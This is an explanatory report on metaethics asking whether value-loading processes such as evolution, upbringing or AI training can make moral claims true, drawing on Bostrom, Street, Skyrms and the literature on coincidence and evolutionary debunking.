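# Whether a value-loading process can produce moral facts without an independent moral source

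## The question and the distinctions it depends on

A value-loading process is any causal process by which an agent comes to have the values it has. Examples include natural selection, childhood, and the training of an AI system. Suppose such a process reliably leaves agents judging that cruelty is wrong. It is then a fact about the agents that they judge cruelty wrong. Is it also a fact that cruelty *is* wrong? If so, did the process produce that fact, or did it at best lead the agents to something that was true regardless of the process?

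These questions belong to metaethics, the part of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A moral fact is whatever makes a moral claim true, such as the fact that a certain act is wrong, as opposed to the fact that somebody believes it is wrong. "Reliably" here means only that the process yields the same judgement time after time. A school that taught every pupil that the earth is flat would be reliable in this sense, so reliability alone doesn't show whether a judgement is correct.

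### Value loading

The phrase "value loading" comes from work on AI. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "the value-loading problem" for the difficulty of giving an artificial agent a chosen final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the example of a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to find a formal goal that captures it. Bostrom adds that the programmer would have similar trouble with justice, freedom or glory.

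As that list shows, value loading succeeds if the AI ends up pursuing whatever value the programmer picked. Someone who loads glory has solved the engineering problem as fully as someone who loads justice. Whether the value was worth loading is a separate question. Even if moral facts exist, capable agents would not necessarily end up with the right values. Bostrom points out that an agent could be superb at working out means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts.

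This report extends the term "value-loading" to evolution and upbringing partly because engineers' methods borrow from them. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, lists five ways to instil values in a machine. Two imitate the history of human values: breeding digital agents by artificial selection, and building a system that picks up values from experience, as people seem to. The better reason is that evolution, upbringing and machine training all raise the same philosophical question. Anyone who wonders whether a machine's trained aversion to cruelty corresponds to a moral fact can wonder the same about the people who trained it, because their aversion has a causal history too.

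### Three meanings of "source"

People who ask for the source of values may be asking how anyone finds out what is valuable, what caused an agent to value the things it does, or what makes a claim about value true. These questions can have different answers, as an example from arithmetic shows. A child believes that seven eights are fifty-six because a teacher drilled it into her, which is the causal source of her belief. She could check this by counting seven rows of eight buttons, but neither the drilling nor the counting makes her belief true.

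In morals, too, on some views, the method of discovering a claim, its constitutive source (what makes it true) and the causes of a person's interest in it are distinct. A follower of Kant may hold that people discover their duties by reasoning, that reason itself makes those duties binding, and that his own interest in duty began with a strict upbringing. Someone else may think that a decision is right simply because the agent reached it by reflecting properly, which makes the method of discovery and the constitutive source the same. A third person may accept a full causal explanation of moral views in terms of upbringing and evolved feeling, and deny that anything makes moral claims true.

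If an AI discovered moral facts, people would have difficulty confirming them. In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) imagine an AI that works as a "moral microscope", detecting moral properties that people miss, and ask how anyone would check it. The only available test is whether its answers cohere with people's other values, principles and judgements about cases, but those are products of the same processes whose results are in doubt.

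Most of the trouble comes from sliding between cause and truth. Here is an argument that does it:

1. Natural selection is the source of the judgement that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers.
2. So natural selection is the source of what parents owe to their children.
3. So parents owe their children more because looking after offspring helped our ancestors to reproduce.

The first line may well be true. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street includes this judgement in a short list of very widespread ones that evolutionary biology can plausibly explain. But "source" means a cause of people's judging something in the first line and what makes the judgement true in the second, and nothing in between justifies the change. Repairing the argument would require a bridge principle of the form "if the process yields X, then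 X is right", which looks implausible once it is written down. Street's list also includes the judgement that a deliberate injury is a reason to shun the offender or seek his punishment. The principle would vindicate that judgement as readily as the one about parental devotion, without anyone having considered whether punishment is a good idea.

The same mistake can lead to scepticism, as when someone concludes that the judgements natural selection produced can't be true because natural selection has no moral aim. A teacher who drilled the multiplication table may have cared only about keeping the classroom quiet, but seven eights are still fifty-six. A disreputable origin might give people a reason to *doubt* a judgement, particularly if it could only be true by coincidence. That is a serious argument, but it needs more premises than the origin alone, and it doesn't show that the judgement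 is false.

### Stance-independence

Disputes about the constitutive source depend on the term "stance-independent". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), a fact is stance-independent if it doesn't depend on the beliefs or attitudes of any agent. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond as an example. The diamond is made of carbon regardless of what people think, and everyone could be wrong about that, but its price of $1000 depends on people, because it would be worth more if we all thought it was. Moral realism, as the term is used here, is the view that some moral facts are stance-independent.

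Taken literally, the definition gives the wrong result for ordinary moral claims, as an example from Street shows. The truth of the claim that Hitler was morally depraved depends on Hitler's own attitudes. If he had valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide, the claim would have been false. Realists accept this. They hold that, *given* what Hitler did value, he was depraved whatever stance anyone, including Hitler, takes towards that verdict or would take after reflection.

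A moral principle is distinct from the cases it applies to. For the realist, "Whoever values genocide is depraved" is true no matter who endorses it, and Hitler's attitudes are part of a case it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids the difficulty by stating moral realism as a claim about principles. The same distinction matters for cruelty, since a cruel act involves an intention and usually somebody's pain, and both are states of mind. A realist can say that the wrongness of cruelty depends on the victim's pain, but not that it depends on anyone's disapproval.

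Constructivists, like realists, can hold that a person is wrong about morality. Street describes a constructivist for whom a consideration gives a person a reason if and only if she would judge that it does in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her judgements and principles fit one another after mutual revision. Suppose a manager sees no reason to stop humiliating a junior colleague in meetings, but also thinks that people deserve respect whatever their rank. If she would keep that principle and drop the habit after working through the conflict, then on this view she already has a reason to stop. She is mistaken in thinking otherwise, because her reasons depend on her values as a whole and not only on her present opinion about the humiliation.

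The dispute between realists and constructivists is narrower than whether morality is a matter of fact or opinion, since both allow that a sincerely held judgement can be false. Street's constructivist denies only that there are evaluative truths independent of the *whole set* of attitudes that people hold or would hold on reflection. This is also why the philosopher Terence Cuneo counts counterfactual attitudes, and not just actual ones, as stances. The two views differ over an agent whose values are perfectly coherent, who has reflected as long as anyone could wish, and who still approves of cruelty. Realists can say that this agent may be wrong, but the constructivist Street describes has no standard left by which to say so. Some antirealists nevertheless think they can justify calling morality "objective". Hopster (2017), for example, builds on Street's position and tries to explain the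 objective features of morality in terms of our attitudes.

Suppose moral facts depended on people's attitudes, as the price of diamonds does, and suppose an advertising campaign had led people to prize diamonds. The campaign would have affected the price only by changing those attitudes. If an old wedding custom had led people to prize diamonds equally, the price would be the same. So even where attitudes make a claim true, the process that instilled them usually doesn't. A constructivist can therefore take a value-loading process seriously as the origin of our values without holding that moral truth consists in having come from it.

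### Five answers to the case of cruelty

Realists disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are irreducibly normative. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) associates this view chiefly with Plato and G. E. Moore, and on Street's account of it, moral facts play no part in causal explanations. In the opening case, non-naturalists hold that cruelty is wrong, that the process did nothing to make it wrong, and that it would have been wrong even if the process had never run.

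For naturalist realists, moral facts are stance-independent but also natural, the kind of fact that science could in principle investigate. Wrongness would be identical with some natural property, much as water is identical with H2O, or natural facts would constitute it. They too say that cruelty is wrong whatever the agents think, and they can add that the process may have responded to the very facts that make it wrong. (Not every naturalist is a realist. Someone who identifies goodness with whatever a person approves of has a perfectly natural property in mind, and a stance-dependent one.)

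Constructivists hold that moral facts are whatever follows from a specified procedure, or from the standpoint of agents who value things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports how the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes this view from realism. Realists think that some procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track independent moral facts, whereas she thinks that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Constructivists say cruelty is wrong if that judgement would survive the right procedure, but they disagree about whom it is wrong for. Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, which rules out cruelty for every rational agent. Street, following Hume, accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who values suffering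 above all else is conceivable and would have reason to torture.

An expressivist thinks that moral judgements express attitudes, or other states that guide action, and don't primarily describe anything. The process has left the agents opposed to cruelty, and anyone who shares their opposition will also say that cruelty is wrong. In A. J. Ayer's blunt early version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval, which is neither true nor false. Simon Blackburn's later "quasi-realism" allows that such judgements can count as true once the attitudes behind them are stable, coherent and widely shared. Reference works differ on whether this leaves expressivists believing in moral facts. *Moral Anti-Realism* says that noncognitivists, the wider family to which Ayer belongs, believe in none,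 while an earlier edition of *Moral Naturalism* credits expressivists with moral facts of a subjective kind.

Error theorists agree with realists that "cruelty is wrong" is meant to state a fact, but deny that any such fact exists. They are usually compared to atheists, who accept that believers mean what they say about God but think it isn't true. On this view, the value-loading process has left all of its agents with an untrue belief. An error theorist can still loathe cruelty as much as anyone and be glad that the agents believe it is wrong.

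None of these five answers implies that a judgement is true just because the process reliably produces it. Constructivism comes closest, but it also requires the judgement to survive the right kind of scrutiny, which a value-loading process may or may not provide. Anyone who wants the process to do more than this must answer three questions.

If cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and a process with no moral aim leaves agents believing that it is wrong, the match between their belief and the moral fact seems to need an explanation. A constructivist who thinks moral truth depends on the agents' own values has much less to explain.

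What would give the outcome authority? The agents think that neither they nor anyone else may be cruel, which goes beyond disliking cruelty. A causal history can explain why they think this without giving them any reason to obey the prohibition. Appealing to a prior duty to heed the process only raises the question of where that duty came from.

With other starting conditions, the process might just as reliably have led its agents to admire cruelty. A realist will say that those agents are wrong about cruelty. Street would have to ask whether their admiration conflicts with their own values, fully worked through. If it doesn't, she has to accept that they have made no mistake.

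## How processes with no moral aim produce stable values

Natural selection has no aim, moral or otherwise, but it can give animals stable habits that look purposeful. Black-headed gulls quickly remove empty eggshells from their nests, a habit that could spread without any gull knowing its benefit. As Mogensen explains in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014), the white lining of the shells attracts predators, so more chicks survived in nests where the gulls removed the shells.

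Many philosophers think human values have a partly similar history. Genes don't contain moral rules such as "keep your promises", so any such account has to explain what natural selection could have acted on and how that turned into moral judgement.

### From tendencies to judgements

Selection can only change a trait that parents pass on through their genes. Street thinks it implausible that anyone inherits a judgement like "one ought to help those who help you" in this way. When people disagree about such a judgement, culture and upbringing probably explain most of the difference. Our ancestors could instead have inherited a simpler, unreflective pull towards treating one thing as calling for another. A bird may feel such a pull to feed its chicks, and a chimpanzee may experience a threat to its infant as calling for protection.

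On this account, our ancestors differed in what they felt drawn to do, partly for genetic reasons. Those who felt drawn to protect their young left more descendants, so the tendency spread. Much later, humans developed language, and with it the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. People could then judge that the fact that an action would help their child was a reason to do it, whereas their ancestors had simply helped. Selection thus influenced moral judgements indirectly, by shaping the tendencies that people later put into words.

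Culture and argument can move the judgements far from where they began. Suppose a headteacher feels a strong pull to give her nephew a job. Her neighbours will call this a duty in some societies and corruption in others. She may also reflect that she'd be angry if another school passed over her daughter for the head's relative, and decide not to hire him. The pull may be as strong as before, but her judgement has changed. As Street points out, such reflection always tests some values against others.

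### Kin selection and reciprocity

Selection would favour looking after oneself for obvious reasons. Helping others is harder to explain, because the helper loses something and someone else benefits. Biologists have two standard explanations.

The first is kin selection, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton put into mathematical form in 1964. In the simplest case, a gene that disposes its bearer to help will spread if

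*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. The remaining term, *r*, measures relatedness. It is roughly the chance that the recipient carries a copy of the same gene through common descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Say that an act of help costs an animal one offspring and gives the recipient three more. If the recipient is a sister, *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds the cost, so the tendency spreads. If she is a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375 and the tendency dies out. A cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring before selection favoured helping her.

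Some evidence suggests that relatedness also affects human attachment. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) describes work by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who found that step-parents were more likely than biological parents to abuse or kill a child. The difference remained when they compared stepfathers who had been present from birth with biological fathers who had spent the early months in the army or in jail. This counts against the cultural explanation that the difference arises because step-parents arrive late and miss the early months of bonding.

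Moral judgements don't follow Hamilton's arithmetic, though. Hardly anyone believes that a sister has exactly four times the claim on us that a cousin has. Adoptive parents are usually genetically unrelated to their children, yet most would say they owe them what any parent owes. We would expect this if selection produced a rough pull towards whoever is close and people worked out the duties later.

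Kin selection can't explain help between strangers or friends. Biologists explain it with reciprocal altruism, a theory that Robert Trivers proposed in 1971. Suppose an animal gives up a piece of food worth one unit to it, and its hungry neighbour gains three. If the neighbour returns the favour when their positions are reversed, each comes out two units ahead. On average, helping benefits the helper as long as the chance of a return is better than one in three. A neighbour who takes the food and never returns the favour does better still, so the practice survives only if helpers can recognise cheats and stop helping them.

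Gratitude and anger are well suited to sustaining reciprocal altruism. Street accordingly uses reciprocal altruism to explain three of the widespread judgements she lists: that we should treat people well if they have treated us well, that altruists deserve admiration and reward, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish the person who does it.

### How good the evidence is

Street has two main pieces of evidence for this. The first is a thought experiment in which she reverses each of the widespread judgements she cites, so that we owe more to strangers than to our own children, someone's kindness to us is a reason to harm them, and altruists deserve punishment. If such judgements prevailed across times and cultures, she says, that would count strongly against Darwinian influence. But people almost everywhere lean the other way.

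That is a fair point against anyone who thinks selection had no influence, but it doesn't show that the influence was genetic. A society that taught its members to abandon their children wouldn't last long either, whatever genes they had. The second piece of evidence helps because chimpanzees seem to treat another chimpanzee's sharing food with them, grooming them or backing them in the hierarchy as a reason to do something similar in return. If so, the tendency is probably older than human moral teaching. Street calls these claims plausible and says they need proper testing. She also describes her whole evolutionary account as speculation and trusts its outline more than its details.

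She warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Mogensen explains that a trait can also spread by chance, particularly in a small population, or because it is genetically linked to a useful trait or is a side effect of one. It can also be left over from ancestry. Whales' horizontal tails, for example, are no better suited to the sea than the vertical tails of fish. Whales have them because they descend from land mammals whose spines flexed up and down as they ran.

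The capacity for moral judgement could fit more than one of these descriptions. Selection may have favoured people who thought in terms of right and wrong because they cooperated better. Or moral judgement may be a side effect of language and general intelligence working on older social feelings, and was never itself selected for. Researchers still disagree. The account above doesn't depend on the answer, since it treats full moral judgement as a late addition to much older tendencies. It requires only that people with very different tendencies would have made correspondingly different judgements.

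An evolutionary explanation of a value does not exclude other explanations. One person may explain why a father values his daughter's safety by describing his upbringing, and another by describing the reproductive success of his remote ancestors. As Mogensen stresses, causes within an organism's lifetime and causes in its evolutionary past complement each other.

### Dividing a cake

Kin selection and reciprocity bear on whether to help somebody, but moral judgements also concern how much each person should get. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this in his book *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) and worked through the mathematics in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*.

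Two people find a chocolate cake that neither has any special claim to. Each demands a share without knowing what the other will ask for. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing.

In laboratory experiments, most people demand half the cake, but the standard theory of rational choice doesn't predict this. If one player demands 90%, the other does best by demanding 10%, and vice versa. A 90–10 split is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing her demand alone, and so is every other split that uses up the cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* discusses an attempt to single out one split, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Players evaluate each split without knowing which share will be theirs. Under a 90–10 split, a player has an even chance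 of getting 90% or 10%, so she can expect half the cake on average, but she can expect the same under every other split that uses up the cake.

Skyrms replaces the rational players with a large population whose members don't deliberate at all. In the smallest version of the model, every member has a fixed demand: 1/3 (the "modest"), 1/2 (the "fair") or 2/3 (the "greedy"). They meet in random pairs. The more cake a type wins, the more offspring it leaves, and offspring make the same demand as their parents. On a cultural reading, people copy whoever is doing well. The shares of the three types change according to the replicator equation:

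d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*U*ᵢ − *Ū*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that makes demand *i*, *U*ᵢ is the average amount of cake those players win, and *Ū* is the average for the whole population. The equation has no term for fairness. A type's share grows when its players win more than the average, and it grows faster the bigger their lead.

The modest always win 1/3. The fair win 1/2 unless they meet someone greedy, so their average is 1/2 × (1 − the greedy share). The greedy win 2/3, but only from the modest, which gives them 2/3 × the modest share. Here are two starting points:

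| Starting shares (modest, fair, greedy) | Starting payoffs (modest, fair, greedy) | Population average | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 2/9 | 8/27 (about 0.30) | Everyone demands 1/2 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 1/3, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.24 | Half demand 1/3, half demand 2/3 |

In the first run, only the greedy start below average, so they shrink while the modest and the fair grow. Once the greedy make up less than a third of the population, the fair win more than 1/3 on average and pull ahead of the modest. The greedy could catch up with the modest only if the modest exceeded half the population, which can't happen here because the fair are always at least as numerous. So the greedy die out, the fair keep outgrowing the modest, and eventually everyone demands half.

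In the second run, the modest do best at the start and multiply. This helps the greedy more than the fair, because a greedy player wins 2/3 against a modest partner and a fair player wins only 1/2. The fair do worse than the modest as long as the greedy make up more than a third of the population. The greedy never fall that low, because by then the modest would exceed half the population and the greedy would be growing again. The fair therefore disappear, and the population settles at equal numbers of modest and greedy players, who all win 1/3 on average.

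Both outcomes are stable, in the sense that small departures from them die out. If a few people start demanding half in the mixed population, they meet a greedy partner half the time and average 1/4, less than the 1/3 everyone else averages. If a few people start demanding 2/3 in the fair population, they get almost nothing. The mixed outcome also wastes cake. Two greedy players lose all of it when they meet, and two modest players leave a third uneaten, so the average member gets 1/3, compared with 1/2 in the fair population.

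### How often the fair outcome wins

The outcome for such a population depends on where it starts. More starting points lead to equal division than to the mixed outcome, but Skyrms concedes that the rest are too many to ignore. He also studied a larger version of the game, in which players may demand from zero to ten slices of a ten-slice cake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sampled starting points at random and found that about 62% led to equal division. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) gives the same figure. This figure depends on treating every starting point as equally likely, and there is no particular reason to think that this was true of early human populations.

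A much stronger result follows if players tend to meet their own kind. If a type makes up a share *x* of the population, its members now meet one another with probability *x* + 1/5 × (1 − *x*), where random pairing would give just *x*. The modest and the greedy then balance at 5/8 and 3/8, and they still average 1/3 of the cake. A few fair newcomers can expect 0.35, because they sometimes meet each other and split the cake evenly. They therefore spread, and equal division follows from every starting point that includes any fair players. Skyrms proves that this holds not only for the replicator equation but under any rule that makes a type grow when it beats the average and shrink when it falls short.

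Skyrms thinks these two results explain different things. An outcome that is stable but depends on the starting point gets what he calls a "how possible" explanation, which shows how it could have happened. When every starting point leads to the same outcome, the explanation comes close to showing why it had to happen, if the model is right.

Neither result makes stability a test of fairness. With random pairing, the same equation and payoffs can lead to either of two stable outcomes, only one of which most people would call fair. Someone who approved of whatever was stable would have to approve of both. Adding correlation makes the unfair outcome unstable, but it would be odd to conclude that correlation makes it unfair, since people who consider an equal split fair don't first ask how often greedy players meet each other. Skyrms identifies equal division as the equilibrium that commonly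 held norms of justice select, so his standard of fairness comes from outside the model.

In his signalling model, one player sees which of two situations has arisen and sends one of two signals, and the other player has to respond correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a simple version, nearly every starting population arrives at a working code. There are two possible codes, and either can emerge. Neither would be a mistake, since both serve everyone equally well. In the mixed population of the cake game, by contrast, a greedy player takes twice as much as her modest partner only because she asked for it, and her partner could reasonably object.

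### Behaviour and norms of justice

D'Arms and colleagues wrote their own simulation, with a finite population and an element of chance, and it closely reproduced these results. They doubt that the game resembles anything in our ancestors' lives, because it's unclear who would have taken the cake away when the demands were too high. They allow that the food might spoil while people argued, or that the argument might end in a costly fight. But people who divide things in this way usually know one another, so they don't meet at random. A sensible greedy person would look for a modest partner, which is the reverse of the correlation that favours equal division. Social carnivores dividing their prey might offer a test. Based on a brief search and the nature documentaries they have seen, they suspect that lions, at least, don't share equally.

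Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, also objects to the assumption of symmetry. When two of our ancestors reached the same fruit tree, one was usually stronger or faster and could take the fruit. He thinks alliances mattered more. Two animals with strengths of 4 and 3 can together drive off one with a strength of 6. The weaker partner needs something in return for joining, but an ally who asks for little is attractive, so a weak animal may do best by accepting small shares and being chosen often. Kitcher doesn't claim to have solved this game, which he expects to be mathematically messy. He says he made the same simplification in his own earlier work.

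These are serious objections to the model as prehistory, and the replies answer them only in part. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, maintains that the bargaining game is quite general, and at least as important for a theory of the social contract as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. He accepts that large changes in the correlations in who meets whom can reverse his result, but adds that the same is true of almost any game. He also reports that when players bargain with their neighbours, correlation arises without being built in, and equal division becomes both faster and more common. Alexander (2000), in *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice*, develops a spatial model of this kind in answer to D'Arms and colleagues. Neighbours are at least a believable source of correlation, but archaeologists and anthropologists would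 have to determine whether our ancestors' neighbourhoods had enough of it.

Even if the game matched prehistory perfectly, Kitcher would still object that it explains why people might come to demand half, but not the special attitude that people with a norm of justice take towards anyone who demands more. In the model, a greedy newcomer among fair people does badly and leaves few descendants, but the others have no reason to resent him or to distinguish him from anybody else whose interests conflict with theirs. Most of us do make that distinction. We may be annoyed when someone reaches the last seat on the train before us, but we don't accuse him of injustice. D'Arms and colleagues mention "substantial doubts" about the step from demanding half to a concept of justice, but set them aside to concentrate on whether the model is realistic.

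Skyrms replies that he chose his words carefully and meant to make only a modest claim when he called the model "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice". That claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't answer Kitcher's point. Reciprocal altruism might supply part of what is missing, since it helps explain why selection would favour anger at cheats. It would still not explain the step from being angry with someone to judging that he deserves it.

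The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a model of this kind could support a claim about what people ought to do, because the theory already contains the modest norm that agents of limited rationality should serve their own interests as best they can. Fair division might then follow from self-interest. It does in a population where everyone else demands half, since anyone who asks for more gets nothing. In the mixed population, however, a person who demands half averages 1/4 when she could have had 1/3, so demanding a fair share is against her self-interest.

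## Causal surprises and lawful processes

Kin selection and reciprocity partly explain how evolution, which has no moral aim, could produce people devoted to their children and friends. The result can still seem astonishing. Elephants evolved in a way that leaves them to starve once their last teeth wear out, yet evolution also produced people who feel sorry for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the risks of AI, explores this astonishment in his dialogue *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008). One speaker keeps asking how an unloving universe came to contain love, and the other keeps replying that this is no mystery.

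Some of the questioner's cases are hard to explain with a simple evolutionary story. Parents love adopted children, but the respondent points out that parents were never trying to spread their genes. They have feelings that once had that effect, and an adopted baby can trigger those feelings too. Some people die for their friends, a trait that natural selection would seem to remove quickly. But people try to tell true friends from fair-weather ones, and someone with many true friends is a formidable opponent, so selection could favor a capacity for real loyalty even if it occasionally kills.

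Gandhi, who tried to serve all humanity whether or not it served him in return, is a harder case. The respondent at first says little more than that Gandhi believed certain things about what people should do, and did them. The questioner fairly objects that this could explain any behaviour. The respondent then suggests that people who argue about what to do, and who have some empathy, a sense of fairness and a liking for simple principles, might arrive at a general rule against hurting people. The respondent adds that Gandhi's conduct must have had lawful causes unless it was magic. No doubt it did, but his assassin's conduct had lawful causes too, so having them doesn't distinguish moral conduct from immoral conduct.

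Yudkowsky's main point is that anyone who finds love causally surprising has a poor model of evolution and should change the model. He doesn't need a complete account of Gandhi to make this point. The questioner then asks a different question, which is how such a callous process created anything *nicer* than itself.

One possible answer is that somebody directed evolution towards love. The respondent asks how this director came to prefer love, and adds that the director must have evolved too. A theist would deny that the director evolved, since a God who has always been loving has no history to explain. But this takes love as given, and the questioner wanted to know where it came from.

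The respondent answers that "nicer" is a comparison by human standards. People value life and happiness, look back at the process that made them, and marvel that it produced creatures with those values. Creatures who prized silence above everything could likewise marvel that a noisy planet had produced minds able to appreciate silence. The speakers agree that love may be a "moral miracle" in the sense that it is wonderful by the values evolution produced, but that doesn't make it improbable.

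Finally, the questioner wonders whether evolution gave us access to something beyond ourselves. The respondent thinks this would require too great a coincidence. People may have evolved to like flowers, for example, because flowers grow on fertile land, where there is fruit and game. If the stars also spelled out that flowers are beautiful, for reasons unrelated to fruit or game, their agreement with our taste would be extraordinary.

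The dialogue involves two matches. The first is between human values and the standards by which humans judge their own origins, which is unremarkable because those standards are the same values. A moral realist believes in a second match, between human values and moral facts that don't depend on them. Explaining the first match doesn't explain the second. If anything, Yudkowsky's remark about the stars describes the problem the realist faces.

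### Lawful causes and unexplained matches

A coincidence is a match between two things that no common cause, causal link or other connection explains. People often also require the match to be unlikely. Mogensen quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who call a conjunction of events a coincidence if it is very unlikely, significant in some way, not contrived by anyone, and made up of independent events. The philosopher David Owens keeps only the last condition, defining a coincidence as an event whose parts have independent causes.

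Mogensen thinks Owens is closer to the truth, and adapts an example from him. Suppose a man prays every afternoon for the sun to rise the next day, and says that its rising is no coincidence. We would take him to mean that his prayers help to bring the sun up, and we would disagree, even though the sunrise is predictable. Coincidences occur even in mathematics, where nothing could have been otherwise. The thirteenth digit of both π and *e* is 9, and apparently nothing connects the two facts. Mogensen therefore distinguishes whether anything explains a match from whether the match is surprising.

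Lando (2017) argues in *Coincidence and Common Cause* that a coincidence doesn't require independent causes either. In her main example, a boy throws a ball too high. It strikes the high A on a piano on one balcony, then bounces to another balcony and strikes the high A on a piano there. It is a coincidence that the two notes are the same, even though a single throw caused both and the first bounce led to the second.

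In *What's the coincidence in debunking?* (2022), the philosopher Harjit Bhogal imagines two people who each toss a fair coin at home once a day, and whose coins always land the same way up. If the laws of nature are deterministic, those laws and the state of the universe at the Big Bang together fix every toss, so both sequences have a complete lawful explanation with a common origin. Yet nobody puzzled by the match would be satisfied with "the Big Bang". They would suspect that someone was lying or that the coins weren't fair.

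Philosophers disagree about why such an answer fails. Lando thinks the sameness of the two notes is a relation between them, and that someone could explain why each note was an A without explaining that relation. Bhogal, in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, accepts that the ball's path explains why the notes match, but thinks it explains this badly. The notes would also have matched if both had been low Gs, and the ball's exact path is irrelevant to that possibility.

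He contrasts the pianos with a real discovery by John Arbuthnot, an eighteenth-century doctor, who found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 successive years. A list of the causes of every birth would imply this pattern but make it look like an enormous fluke. The evolutionary explanation is much better. Selection tends to produce equal numbers of males and females at sexual maturity, and more boys than girls die in infancy, so more boys are born. This explanation would have led us to expect the pattern even if London's families had had entirely different children. *Explaining coincidences* (2021) rejects both Lando's account and Bhogal's in favour of a third, but accepts Lando's point that a common cause doesn't rule out coincidence.

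Even if biologists and psychologists could trace every cause of the judgement that cruelty is wrong, and a realist could say exactly what makes cruelty wrong, the two accounts together might not explain why the judgement is correct. Similarly, explaining how each of two tossed coins landed doesn't explain why they agree. So it isn't enough for a realist to say that our values arose lawfully.

Realists could accept the coincidence, but scientists often count an unexplained match against a theory. The faint radiation left over from the early universe has almost exactly the same temperature in every direction. On one version of the Big Bang theory, some of the regions it comes from were always too far apart to affect one another, so their agreement would be a coincidence. According to Bhogal, cosmologists took this as a powerful reason to reject that version. He thinks the same reasoning applies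 in ethics. If realism makes the match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts a big coincidence, we have reason to give up either realism or the belief that they match. Bedke (2014) argues in *No Coincidence?* that if non-naturalist realism is right, it would be "cosmically coincidental" for our basic normative beliefs to be true, and that this undermines whatever justification they had.

### Street's dilemma

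Street gave the best-known version of this challenge in 2006. She starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on what people value. She then asks realists how that influence is related to the evaluative truths they believe in. They can answer either that it is unrelated to those truths or that it is related.

If evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to independent evaluative truths, then relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might land there, but only by luck, because the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. Since the number of possible evaluative judgements is vast, Street concludes that most of ours would probably be false. She rejects this conclusion as far-fetched and counts it against the realism that leads to it.

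A realist might answer that people can correct for evolution's influence on their values by reflecting and arguing, and that they have changed their minds about a great deal over the centuries. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but replies that a person can only assess values by using other values. Someone may give up a prejudice against foreigners because it offends her sense of fairness, but her sense of fairness has an evolutionary history too. If the original values had no connection with the truth, reflection would mean using unreliable values to correct other unreliable values.

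Mogensen says this is false as a general claim about reflection. He borrows a case from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which six witnesses describe the number plate of a getaway car. Two independently report X7841A, and the other four give wildly different numbers. A detective may reasonably believe the two who agree, even though most of the reports are then wrong. In the same way, a person could start with mostly false moral beliefs, keep the few that fit together, and end up with mostly true ones.

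The case shows that reflection can improve a bad stock of beliefs. But the detective trusts the matching reports because two witnesses are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. If both had copied down the number of the wrong car, their agreement would be worthless as evidence. Moral judgements that fit together may be more like that second case, since the same selection pressures could have shaped all of them. Mogensen claims only that the improvement is possible in principle, but realists need a reason to think it has happened.

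They can instead say that selection and evaluative truth are related. Street considers this more plausible, and discusses what she calls the tracking account. According to this account, our ancestors did better because they could recognise evaluative truths, and we inherited that ability. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured humans for responding to reasons, much as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. If so, people believe they should look after their children partly because it is true.

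Street points out that this is a scientific hypothesis, so it has to compete with other hypotheses. She proposes a rival, the adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgements helped our ancestors by connecting circumstances with useful responses. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap shuts when an insect lands on it. Similarly, the judgement that a favour deserves a favour in return connects help received with help given. Unlike a reflex, this judgement is conscious and a person can revise it, but it could have spread for a similar reason. It would have had the same effect on reproduction whether or not it was true.

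She thinks her account is much better than the tracking account. It is simpler, because it explains the spread of a judgement without mentioning evaluative truths at all. It is also clearer, because parents who thought they should feed their children had more surviving children as a result of feeding them. The tracking account adds that the parents were right, but doesn't explain how being right helped. Non-naturalists have particular trouble explaining this, because on their view moral facts don't cause anything.

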